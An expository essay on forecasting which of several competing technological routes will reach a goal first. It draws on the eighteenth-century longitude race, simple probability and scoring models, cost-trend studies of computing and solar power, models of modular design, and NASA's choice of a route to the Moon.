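# Forecasting Which Technological Route Will Reach a Goal First

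## What a race between technological routes is

People who want a new capability often try several technologies for it at once. Governments have to guess which will succeed first when they divide research money, and so do companies when they decide what to build. Most technology forecasts predict when a capability will arrive, which is a separate question from which technology will provide it. The eighteenth-century search for a way to find longitude at sea is a good first example, because two very different technologies competed for one prize and historians still disagree about who won.

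### The longitude prize

A navigator can find latitude, the north–south position, from the height of the Sun or a star above the horizon. Finding longitude, the east–west position, requires some kind of clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, or one degree every four minutes, so a sailor who knows both the local time and the time in Greenwich at that moment can convert the difference into degrees. Sailors could get the local time from the sky, but it was hard to know the time in Greenwich from the middle of an ocean.

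Without a way to find their longitude, sailors relied on dead reckoning, which meant estimating their position from compass course and logged speed. *The History of the Chronometer* (Gould, 1921) gives an example of how this could go wrong. In 1741 George Anson, with a crew dying of scurvy, sailed north to the latitude of the island of Juan Fernández without knowing whether it lay to the east or the west. He sailed west to within a few hours of it, lost faith in the reckoning, and turned back east as far as the coast of Chile.

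By then Parliament had already offered money for something better. The Longitude Act of 1714, according to the extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*, promised the "First Author" of a method £10,000 for finding longitude to within one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The top prize was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Book spotlight* (2025).

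Isaac Newton advised the committee that considered the Act. His opinion, which Royal Museums Greenwich quotes, described several methods as "true in the Theory, but difficult to execute". One was a watch that keeps exact time at sea. Newton objected that the ship's motion, heat and cold, damp, and the change of gravity with latitude would upset it, and that "such a Watch hath not yet been made". Another used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which tell the time because astronomers can predict them, but nobody could observe them from a moving deck through the long telescopes required. The remaining method used our own Moon, whose place among the stars also tells the time because it shifts by about its own width every hour. Newton thought the theory of the Moon's motion was good enough to fix a ship's longitude within two or three degrees, but not within one.

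Newton did not pick a winner among the methods for determining longitude, but in January 1742 a dozen experts, including the clockmaker George Graham and the astronomer James Bradley, agreed that the watch would be the best method. Their note is on a document that Royal Museums Greenwich catalogues as *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude*.

### Two arrivals in one decade

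The watch came from John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, his first sea clock, H1, went to Lisbon and back in 1736 and on the return showed that the ship was 60 miles off course. H2 had a fundamental flaw and never went to trial. Harrison spent 19 years on H3, which had trouble keeping time accurately enough. H4 looked like a large pocket watch, and nobody in the 1750s regarded pocket watches as serious precision instruments, but its large balance beat five times a second and a ship's motion had little effect on it.

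On a voyage to Jamaica that ended in January 1762, H4 was off by five seconds after allowance for its known rate of gain or loss. The Naval Historical Society of Australia converts that error to rather less than one mile. The minutes of the commissioners who administered the prize, in the Cambridge Digital Library, record £2,500 for Harrison and a demand for a second trial. On that trial, to Barbados in 1764, the error was under ten miles, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found*, which was within the Act's strictest limit of thirty miles.

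Meanwhile, the Moon had become usable for finding longitude. Tobias Mayer, an astronomer in Göttingen, had produced tables of its motion accurate to about half a minute of arc, according to *Tobias Mayer's Claim for the Longitude Prize* (2009). The Moon takes about a minute to move that far, and a minute of time is a quarter of a degree of longitude, so the tables left room for errors in the sailor's observation. Bradley, who had backed the watch in 1742, tested them and concluded that with a good instrument they would bring a ship within one degree. Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* reports that Maskelyne tried the method on the way to St Helena in 1761 and was 1½ degrees out on arrival, while dead reckoning was out by up to 10 degrees. It adds that the calculations were very long, so Maskelyne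 organised the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of the Moon's positions worked out in advance, and that the data for 1767 were ready for the printer by the end of 1766.

Which route came first depends on the goal. If the goal was to find longitude within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, the watch came first, in 1762 by the Harrisons' reckoning and in 1764 by the Board of Longitude's. If the goal was a method that ships in general could adopt, the lunar method has a better claim, because H4 was a single, very costly watch, while printers could produce as many almanacs as sailors would buy. The Act allowed both readings. It required a solution "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted by the Cambridge Digital Library) but did not settle whether one superb watch qualified.

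According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, Viscount Barrington, a commissioner of the Board of Longitude, told the Commons in 1765 that the Board did not doubt the trial of Harrison's watch but needed to know how the watch worked and whether others could copy it. Parliament then offered Harrison £10,000 for explaining the watch and held back the rest of the prize until other makers could produce similar ones. The Harrisons complained that the commissioners had changed the rules. At the least, the commissioners had spelled out, after the trial, a condition that the 1714 Act left vague. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Board became a standing body largely in response to these disputes over what counted as a fair test.

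### Goal, route and route forecast

A *goal* is a capability stated precisely enough for others to tell whether and when anyone has reached it. Finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies is a goal, but "solving the longitude" is too vague to be one.

A *route* is a distinct technical approach to the goal, which could succeed while the others fail. Finding longitude with a watch and finding it from the Moon's position were separate routes, since a fault in a balance spring could not have affected Mayer's lunar tables. How finely to divide routes depends on the question. Someone betting on clocks against astronomy would count Harrison's H3 and H4 timekeepers as one route. A clockmaker deciding what to build in 1750 should count them as two, because H4 worked and H3 never quite worked.

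A *route forecast* predicts which route will reach the goal first. It is narrower than technology forecasting, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines as covering a technology's timing, its performance and how fast it spreads.

The route that reaches a goal first also need not be the best technology for it or win the market. First versions are usually poor. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and that the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a couple of tweets' worth of text and failed for good after three weeks. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while competitors worked on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. Korzekwa describes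 these patterns as an impression from a biased sample and gives about even odds that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong. The essay lists the atomic bomb as a clear exception, because its builders needed a usable weapon from the start.

The longitude problem shows how the three things differ. Gould, judging by the trial, held that the chronometer (the later name for Harrison's kind of watch) had proved its "definite superiority over all other methods". The Whipple Museum's *Navigational Arts*, judging by what sailors did, holds that no single method solved the problem, because chronometers were expensive and fragile, many navigators distrusted them, and the safest practice was to use every technique together. According to *A not so brief history of lunar distances*, chronometers became common and affordable only by the middle of the nineteenth century, when the lunar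 method began to die out. This was most of a century after the watch's first success.

### The arithmetic of a race

The simplest model gives each route the same chance of arriving in every year, so long as it has not arrived already. Call the yearly rates *a* for route A and *b* for route B. In any short stretch of time the chances that A arrives and that B arrives stand in the ratio *a* to *b*, and the chance that both do is negligible. Whenever the race happens to end, then, the probability that A ended it is A's share of the total:

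P(A first) = a / (a + b)

The average wait for a route is one divided by its rate. If routes A and B have average waits of 10 and 20 years, their rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per year, and A wins with probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. B still wins one race in three, so even a forecaster who knew both rates exactly and picked A would be wrong that often.

The rates of unlikely routes add up in the same way. If the favourite, with an average wait of 10 years, competes against five obscure routes with average waits of 50 years each, the five have a combined rate of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 per year. This equals the favourite's rate, so there is an even chance that one of the five wins.

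Most routes have several prerequisites. The lunar method needed accurate tables, an instrument that could measure the Moon's distance from a star on a rolling deck, and an almanac that spared sailors the calculation. A route is ready only when its last prerequisite is, and that prerequisite is its *bottleneck*. If three independent prerequisites each have a 50% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one budget pays for all three, so that they tend to succeed or stall together, the chance is between 12.5% and 50%. For a route with three independent prerequisites to have an even chance, each prerequisite needs a chance of about 79%. When the dates depend on each other in ways too complicated for simple multiplication, a computer can draw them at random many thousands of times and count the results. One Monte Carlo model does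 this for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer.

A route with several prerequisites can also have an earlier average arrival date than its rival and still be less likely to win. Suppose a route has three independent prerequisites, each arriving at a constant rate with an average wait of 10 years. The route's average wait is then 18.3 years, but it beats a one-step route with an average wait of 20 years only about 46% of the time. The one-step route has a 14% chance of arriving within three years, compared with less than 2% for the other. Its occasional very long waits raise its average, but they don't outweigh these early wins.

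Constant rates are a simplification. Harrison's chances, for example, changed between 1735 and 1759. But the model gives a sense of how much uncertainty remains even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

### Scoring a route forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. The forecaster divides 100% among the named routes and an extra option, "none of these". When the race ends, the winner counts as 1 and every other option as 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. Certainty in the right route scores 0, and certainty in a wrong one scores 2. Four options at 25% each score 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 whichever one wins, so a forecast over four options has to score below 0.75 to do better than an even split.

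Suppose that someone in 1742 had given the watch 50%, the Moon 30%, Jupiter's moons 10% and "none of these" 10%. If the watch wins, the score is 0.36. If the Moon wins, it is 0.76, slightly worse than the 0.75 that equal guesses would get. The last option is included because the winner may be something that nobody listed, and a forecaster who leaves it out should get a worse score when that happens. Forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probabilities they really hold. It takes a series of races to tell a forecaster's skill from luck.

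Most route forecasts in the historical record carry no probabilities at all. The navigator Andrew Mackay wrote in a manual of 1804, which the Whipple Museum quotes, that the lunar method would probably "always claim the pre-eminence", because the least accident could alter a timekeeper's rate. For forecasts of this kind four plainer checks will do:

- Did the top-ranked route win?
- Was the winner on the list?
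- How wrong was the date?
- Did the forecaster foresee the further progress of the *established route*, the technology already in use?

Mackay's top-ranked route lost the market, although the eventual winner was on his list, and his "always", read as a date, was completely wrong. The experts of 1742 did better, because the route they chose was the first to meet the Act's limit. But they gave no date, and calling a route "best" is not quite the same as predicting that it will be first. Asking about the established route helps avoid the common error of comparing a new technology's future with the old one's present. In navigation the established route was dead reckoning, and sailors went on using it alongside both new methods.

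These checks measure accuracy, which the National Research Council committee thought was the wrong test. It judged a forecast by whether people made better decisions with it than they would have without it. The Board of Longitude's example supports the committee's view, because the Board supported both methods and did not need to know which would win. But the committee's test is harder to apply than a check of which route arrived, because it depends on the decisions people would have made without the forecast, which nobody can observe.

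### What might decide a race

There are four main views of what decides these races. The first is that the route whose performance improves fastest will win, so forecasters should measure trends. The second is that the route with small, separable parts will win, because engineers can test and improve them one at a time. The third is that a route that depends on knowledge nobody yet has will lose to one that doesn't. The fourth is that the outcome depends on the money, people, tools and users a route already has, or on chance, in which case no one can predict it. The longitude race alone doesn't show which view is right, because the lunar method needed better astronomy, the watch method needed a better machine, and both arrived within a few years of each other.

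The races in flight, computing devices, genome sequencing and early AI methods are finished, so they can be used to test the four views. The race to human-level AI, between copying a brain and engineering a mind without copying one, is still under way. For chip lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon, and for quantum computers, forecasters recorded their choice of route in advance, so the four checks apply directly to those forecasts.

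## The view that the fastest-improving route wins

A route that starts far behind its rivals can still win if it improves faster than they do. On this view, improvement rates are steady enough to measure, so a forecaster should find out how fast each route has been improving and calculate when one will pass another. Guo, Park and Magee (2016) argue in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* that, because rates are reasonably consistent over time, a technology that improves much more rapidly than a competitor will almost always come to dominate the market, perhaps soon. They infer this from the steadiness of the rates, not from a count of past races, so the claim needs testing.

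### When a faster route overtakes a slower one

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, not by a constant amount. If a route's performance today is *q₀*, its performance after *t* years is

q = q₀ · e^(kt)

where *k* is the *improvement rate*. When *k* is small it is close to the yearly percentage gain. A *k* of 0.10 means a gain of about 10.5% a year, and a *k* of 0.40 means about 49%, because the gains compound. Performance doubles every 0.69/*k* years. The same formula works for a falling cost, with *k* as the rate of the fall.

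Suppose that route A is ahead but route B is improving faster. B catches up when the two performances are equal, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

T = ln(qA/qB) / (kB − kA)

If A starts at 100 and grows at *k* = 0.10, while B starts at 1 and grows at *k* = 0.40, then B overtakes A at T = ln(100)/0.30, or 15.4 years, when both are at about 464.

B, the faster-improving route, wins only if the goal is above the level where it overtakes A. A route reaches a goal *G* after ln(*G*/*q₀*)/*k* years. If the goal is 400, A gets there in 13.9 years and B in 15.0. If the goal is 1,000, A takes 23.0 years and B takes 17.3. A forecaster therefore has to state the goal as a number.

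The overtaking time depends on the head start only through its logarithm, so if B began ten times further back, at 0.1, it would overtake after 23.0 years, a delay of less than eight years. Overestimating B's rate can cause the same delay. If the true rate is 0.30 instead of 0.40, B also takes 23.0 years to overtake, and the crossing level rises from 464 to 1,000.

### The argument from computing power

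The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in the 1970s, when most researchers thought the field lacked ideas rather than computing speed. He compared AI to flight, where some people credit better engines more than better theory: "With enough power, anything will fly" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026).

Moravec (1998) later put a date on the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Robot vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina at finding edges and motion in an image. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. The computing that a given sum could buy had grown a millionfold between 1940 and 1980 and was doubling about every year by the late 1990s, so Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. He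 also expected software to keep up, because AI programs had improved as fast as researchers' hardware. When computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and programs that learned the shapes from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued more broadly that computing has grown exponentially through a succession of technologies, each taking over as the one before it reached its limits. Moravec's chart also runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Because the trend has continued across these changes, it is a more trustworthy guide to when a given amount of computing will be affordable, but it is less useful for forecasting which technology will provide it. No one could have predicted from the record of falling costs up to 1940 that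 transistors would replace tubes.

The trend does favour one route when rival routes use computing to different degrees, and the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that this is the normal case in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of research to claim that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. Sutton argued that this always helps at first, but that the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. In his account, the breakthroughs come from search and learning, the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computation. He explained this pattern by the cost of computing, which keeps falling exponentially while researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same.

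In the example's terms, a program full of expert knowledge is route A, which starts ahead but improves only as fast as people can add knowledge. A program that searches or learns is route B, which starts behind but improves at the same rate as hardware without extra work. A researcher whose project ends before B overtakes A will see the evidence favour A. This part of Sutton's argument explains why capable people might keep choosing the losing route.

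Sutton's evidence in "The Bitter Lesson" is limited to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, in all of which computation won. The essay lists no computation-heavy methods that failed, so it can't show how often betting on computation succeeds. Computation won only once it was available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and the essay gives no way to predict when someone will find such a means.

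Moravec's own dates show a different difficulty, which is that a forecast based on falling computing costs also depends on estimates of how much computing a mind needs and how much money anyone will spend. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating in the early 1970s that a trillion operations a second would match the brain, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could deliver them in about ten years. By the late 1990s the estimate was 100 trillion, in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. The fall in computing costs had continued and even sped up, but Moravec had changed both estimates. The computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, although computing was getting cheaper. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace depended on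 the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher, since the same trend gives different dates for the two.

### How far past trends predict future ones

Past cost records can show whether improvement rates are steady enough to forecast with. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they estimated a technology's rate of improvement from only the previous five yearly changes in cost, then forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

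Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a cost jumps one year, the model does not expect it to return to the old trend line, and the next forecast starts from the new cost. Errors therefore grow with the forecast's horizon, written *τ*, for two reasons: the shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated drift does its damage again every year. With *m* yearly changes to estimate from, and *K* as the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

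K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift. With *m* = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times a year's shock for a forecast one year ahead, 7.7 times for ten years ahead and 14 times for twenty.

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by correlation between one year's shock and the next. With enough correlation the model fitted well at nearly every horizon, partly because they chose the amount of correlation to match the errors. The value they chose was 0.63, while direct estimates from the individual records averaged 0.25. At long horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

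Farmer and Lafond dropped the non-improving technologies using their full records, which a forecaster in the middle of the period could not have seen, so their results slightly overstate how well the method forecasts. They also found that faster-improving technologies improve more erratically. Their fitted line gives a yearly shock of about 0.10 for a technology with *k* = 0.10 and about 0.32 for one with *k* = 0.40. In a race, the fast-improving challenger is therefore usually the hardest route to predict, even though its rate matters most to the forecast.

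### Solar against coal

Farmer and Lafond showed how to use two such trends to estimate the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while the price of coal had fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Because modules are only part of the cost of solar electricity, Farmer and Lafond compared them with a hypothetical technology instead of coal itself. Its cost behaved like the price of coal and was a third of the cost of solar modules in 2013. The overtaking formula gives ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years, so the costs should have crossed in 2024.

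That date is only when the odds become even. Their model gives solar about a 72% chance of being cheaper than its rival by 2030, even if the rival's cost stays the same. It also gives about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Solar has since done better than the trend. A fall of 10% a year would have taken modules from $0.82 a watt in 2013 to about $0.25 in 2025, or roughly a third of a dollar in 2025 money. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives European prices in 2025 of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for two-sided ones, which lead the market. The full cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from $203 per megawatt-hour in 2013 to $43 in 2023, or about 14% a year. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels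 Alternatives* (2025) reports that solar power in 2024 cost 41% less on average than power from the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. This is good evidence for extrapolating trends, because Farmer and Lafond published before most of the fall had happened.

A forecast still has to state the goal, because solar is the cheaper source for a new plant but coal produces more electricity. Coal plants produced 10,476 terawatt-hours in 2025 and solar 2,778, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Solar output rose by 30% that year and has grown more than tenfold since 2015, so coal's lead may not last. But the trend in output has been a worse guide than the trend in cost. Farmer and Lafond noted in an aside, without error estimates, that extrapolating solar's growth would give it 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2025 it supplied just under 9% of electricity, which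 is only part of energy use. Solar power also costs more if it has to be available on demand. Dardour and colleagues put solar with enough batteries for 95% reliability at just below $85 per megawatt-hour at good sites, about twice the cost of solar alone.

Solar power has also stopped getting cheaper, with electricity from new plants costing about the same in 2025 as in 2023. Equipment and installation became cheaper in 2025, but higher financing costs cancelled the savings. Dardour and colleagues attribute the fall of about two-thirds in module prices between 2022 and 2024 mainly to the expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers selling at close to the cost of production. They expect installed costs to fall by about another 40% by 2035, compared with 88% between 2010 and 2025. A forecast that extended the trend up to 2023, and assumed all of it came from technical progress,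 would now be too optimistic.

### Rates for technologies that nobody has measured

Farmer and Lafond needed long cost records, which most technologies don't have. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried using patents instead. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted about five million US patents into 1,757 domains. A domain is a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge, which is close to a route.

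Singh and colleagues estimated each domain's improvement rate from its patents' place in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citation linking older inventions to newer ones run through it. In 30 domains with measured performance, the average centrality of the patents correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to these 30 domains and applied it to the rest. Centrality is measured from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the average. The curve gives a domain at 0.5 a rate of about 15% a year and one at 0.7 about 54%, before a statistical correction. Central patents may indicate that a domain can borrow from advances elsewhere. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for a kind of network-management software.

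A forecaster could use such a table to compare routes before either has a long record. But the 30 measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents. The highest estimates are also the hardest to check, because the fastest of the 1,757 domains are mostly software, where, according to Singh and colleagues, people have rarely if ever measured performance over time. The table uses US patents granted up to mid-2015, so it omits newer routes.

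### Progress in bursts

A steady exponential is an average over many years. Progress can come in jumps, and a race can end between them. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) tracks the best available value of specifications such as memory speed, using the catalogues of two electronics distributors, with 1.74 million products. In the 29 specifications studied most closely, 78% of the episodes of substantial progress lasted a single year. In the three years beginning with such an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average.

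They then tried to forecast, for 204 specifications, whether the best value would improve by at least about 26% in a given year. One model used only four facts about the past trend. The other added 20 facts about the products on sale, such as the number of competing manufacturers and how far typical products lagged behind the best. The second model was worse at ranking the likely advances in 15 of the 19 test years. It was also overconfident. When the chances it gave averaged 24%, advances followed only 11% of the time.

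This supports the view that a forecaster should look at the trend before anything else, but it doesn't show that the trend is a good guide to single years. Advances occurred in 262 of 2,393 cases, and the trend-only model's Brier score (here the mean squared error of the predicted chance of an advance) was 0.0980. Giving every case the same 11% chance, based only on the overall frequency, would have scored slightly better, at about 0.0975.

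Sood and Tellis had found a similar pattern in 2005 in 14 technologies from four markets, where performance rose in steps with long waits between them. Sood, James, Tellis and Zhu (2012) turned this into a forecasting rule, "Step and Wait", and compared it with rival curve-fitting rules, including Moore's law (a constant exponential rate) and the Gompertz curve (an S-shape that flattens out). They found that Step and Wait predicted better and that Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market. Magee's group, by contrast, regards steps and S-curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential. The disagreement is partly about the forecast horizon, because the average rate matters most if two routes will cross in 30 years, while the next jump decides the winner if they are level now.

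### Routes without a trend, and trends that change

A route that does not yet work has no performance to plot. In 1730 nobody could have drawn a trend for the accuracy of clocks at sea, because no clock kept good time there. Farmer and Lafond's records have the same limit, since a technology has no cost history until someone makes it. Forecasters usually plot a component instead, as Moravec did with computer speed, but their forecast then depends on the assumption that the component is the bottleneck.

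John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, rejected that assumption. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to Moravec's 1976 essay, McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough. The two could have agreed on every point of the chart of computing costs and still made different forecasts.

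Established routes can also speed up when they come under pressure. Moravec recalled in 1998 that progress in integrated circuits sped up after experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that the circuits were close to their physical limits. Solutions had existed in laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. The threat was a physical limit rather than a rival technology, but a rival can give companies the same reason to spend.

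A late spurt of this kind can change the result of the worked example. Suppose that after ten years A's owners notice B catching up and double A's improvement rate from 0.10 to 0.20. B then overtakes A after 18.0 years instead of 15.4, at a level of about 1,350 instead of 464. A reaches the goal of 1,000 after 16.5 years, before B does at 17.3, even though B improved faster throughout.

Spending can affect rates of improvement more generally. Under a rival rule called Wright's law, costs fall with the total number of units made, not simply with time. Singh and colleagues note that the two rules give the same curve when production grows exponentially, so cost records often can't separate them. They cite a study of Second World War military products that attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend over time. If production drives improvement, buyers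 who back the expected winner help it win, and measured rates partly reflect past support. Singh and colleagues also mention that a technology's design affects its rate of improvement through how strongly its parts depend on one another.

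## The view that the route with small, separable parts wins

A forecaster who relies on measured improvement rates has to wait until a route has a record. The second view, which favours modular technologies, is appealing because the design alone might be enough for a forecast if the way a technology divides into parts determines how fast it improves. But people use "modular" in three senses, and a route can be modular in one sense and not in the others.

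In the first sense, a route has *separable parts*, which engineers can improve without redesigning the rest. A lamp can take a better bulb with no other change, but a heavier aircraft engine may need a stronger wing. In the second, it uses *small units* that factories build many times over, such as solar panels. In the third, it is a *divisible project*, which managers can share among teams working at the same time, as when the Human Genome Project divided the genome among laboratories. A divisible project need not use small units. The Saturn V Moon rocket was enormous and NASA launched only a handful, but Boeing, North American and Douglas each built a stage of it.

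Each sense suggests a different advantage. Separable parts make an attempted improvement more likely to succeed, small units allow more attempts, and a divisible project can finish sooner because teams work in parallel.

### Why links between parts slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of separable parts. A technology has components, each with its own cost, and these costs add up to the total. Changing one component also changes the cost of the components that depend on it. In the simplest version, every component affects *d* components, counting itself, and *d* is called the *design complexity*.

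Improvement in the model comes from blind trial and error. Each trial picks a component at random, finds the *d* components that a change to it would affect, and draws a new random cost for each of them. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, all the changes stay. Otherwise none of them do. After many trials, *t*, the cost falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. With γ = 1, every cost between zero and the maximum is equally likely on each draw. The formula then gives these results:

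| Design complexity *d* | Fall in cost with each doubling of trials | Trials needed to halve the cost | Chance that a trial succeeds when each component is at a tenth of its maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many | 1 in 222 |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many | 1 in 3.6 million |

The last column explains the results in the others. A component that can be changed on its own, and already costs a tenth of its maximum, improves on one draw in ten. When three components have to change together, a low-cost draw for one usually comes with high-cost draws for the other two, and the trial fails.

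The model also connects design to the improvement rate *k*. If the number of trials grows exponentially at a yearly rate *g*, cost falls exponentially too, with *k* = *g*/(γd). With *g* at 0.30 and γ at 1, *k* is 0.30 for a technology with *d* = 1, 0.10 for *d* = 3 and 0.03 for *d* = 10. If each component affects the same number of others, the total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, although a larger number prolongs the slow start.

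In real designs some components have many more links than others, and in the long run the slowest-improving component determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. A design with four equally slow components improved steadily. When one component was much slower than the rest, the design's cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. This is one possible explanation for the bursts that M'Hamdi and Jeong found in electronics catalogues.

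The model fits Wright's law. Costs typically fall 20% with each doubling of total production, which is about what the formula gives when γd = 3. But many combinations of γ and *d* multiply to three, and γ is hard to measure separately. Even *d* depends on whether a car's fuel system counts as one component or dozens. McNerney and colleagues also note that engineers learn from earlier attempts and often improve a technology by changing the links between components. They proposed comparing the designs of real technologies with their cost records but had not yet done so. A forecaster could use the model to rank two routes whose designs differ greatly, but not to predict when one will overtake the other.

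### Small units built many times

Small units have an advantage even if every technology has the same learning rate. Suppose the cost per unit falls by 20% with each doubling of the number built. A company that has made 1,024 solar panels has gone through ten doublings, so its latest panel costs 11% as much as its first. A company that has built four power stations has gone through two, so its latest station still costs 64% as much as its first.

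Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tested whether technologies with small units also improve faster with experience and spread faster. They compared energy technologies ranging from solar lanterns and cars to nuclear power stations, calling those with small, cheap units "granular" and those with large, expensive ones "lumpy". They then plotted unit size or unit cost against nine measures of performance.

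Granular technologies, which are made of small, separable units, took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, and their costs fell faster with experience. Unit cost accounted for 22% of the variation in the speed of spread. Unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in learning rates, even after excluding savings from building bigger units. In a set of 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to shrink for solar and wind.

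These effects are real but modest. If the data are normally distributed, picking the smaller of two technologies would correctly predict which spread faster about 66% of the time, and which had the higher learning rate about 69% of the time. Most of the variation comes from other factors. The sample also consists of technologies that already worked well enough to sell, so it can show which of them spread quickly, but not which route would have produced a working technology first.

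Unit cost was much more closely related to the number of parts and to working life, accounting for 77% and 80% of the variation, respectively. Cheap units have fewer parts and wear out sooner, so buyers replace them with newer versions more often. But fewer parts are not necessarily separable parts, and in the McNerney model only the links between parts affect the long-run rate of cost reduction.

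This pattern has exceptions that matter for a route forecast. Cars are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they needed roads and changes in how people lived. Nuclear power became more expensive with experience but still spread, with strong government support. IIASA (2020), the research institute where several of the team worked, notes that heat pumps and solar panels need electricity networks and that electric cars need charging stations. Nuno Bento, a co-author, says in the same release that small technologies "are not a panacea".

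### How NASA chose its route to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy announced the goal of landing Americans on the Moon and bringing them back before the end of the decade. NASA compared three main routes.

*Direct ascent* needed a new rocket, Nova, to send a spacecraft of about 150,000 pounds to the Moon. The whole craft would land and then fly home. *Earth-orbit rendezvous* used two Saturn C-5s, a smaller rocket already under contract and later called the Saturn V. One would launch a tanker of liquid oxygen and the other the spacecraft, which would fill up in Earth orbit and then land on the Moon in the same way. *Lunar-orbit rendezvous* needed only one C-5. The main craft would stay in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down to the surface and back in a small lander.

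The third plan saved weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home never went down to the surface. In the direct plan, about 100,000 of the 150,000 pounds served only to slow the craft and land it. A C-5 could send a total of 90,000 pounds to the Moon.

Most engineers disliked the lighter plan at first. NASA's history *Enchanted Rendezvous* reports that when a committee ranked the options in June 1961, none of its six voting members put lunar-orbit rendezvous first. Astronauts would have to find their ship again 240,000 miles from home, and nobody had yet joined two craft even in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for the plan and bypassed superiors to write to NASA's associate administrator. By June 1962 the two main centres for crewed flight, in Houston and Huntsville, supported it, and NASA announced the choice on 11 July.

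Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed programme, gave Congress the estimates the next day, in a hearing printed as the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *NASA Lunar Orbit Rendezvous Decision* (1962). Direct ascent would take at least 20 months longer than lunar-orbit rendezvous, and Earth-orbit rendezvous would take 6 to 15 months longer. Lunar-orbit rendezvous would cost 10 to 15% less than either. It had about the same chance of completing the mission as direct ascent, while Earth-orbit rendezvous had about half that chance, mainly because it needed two launches.

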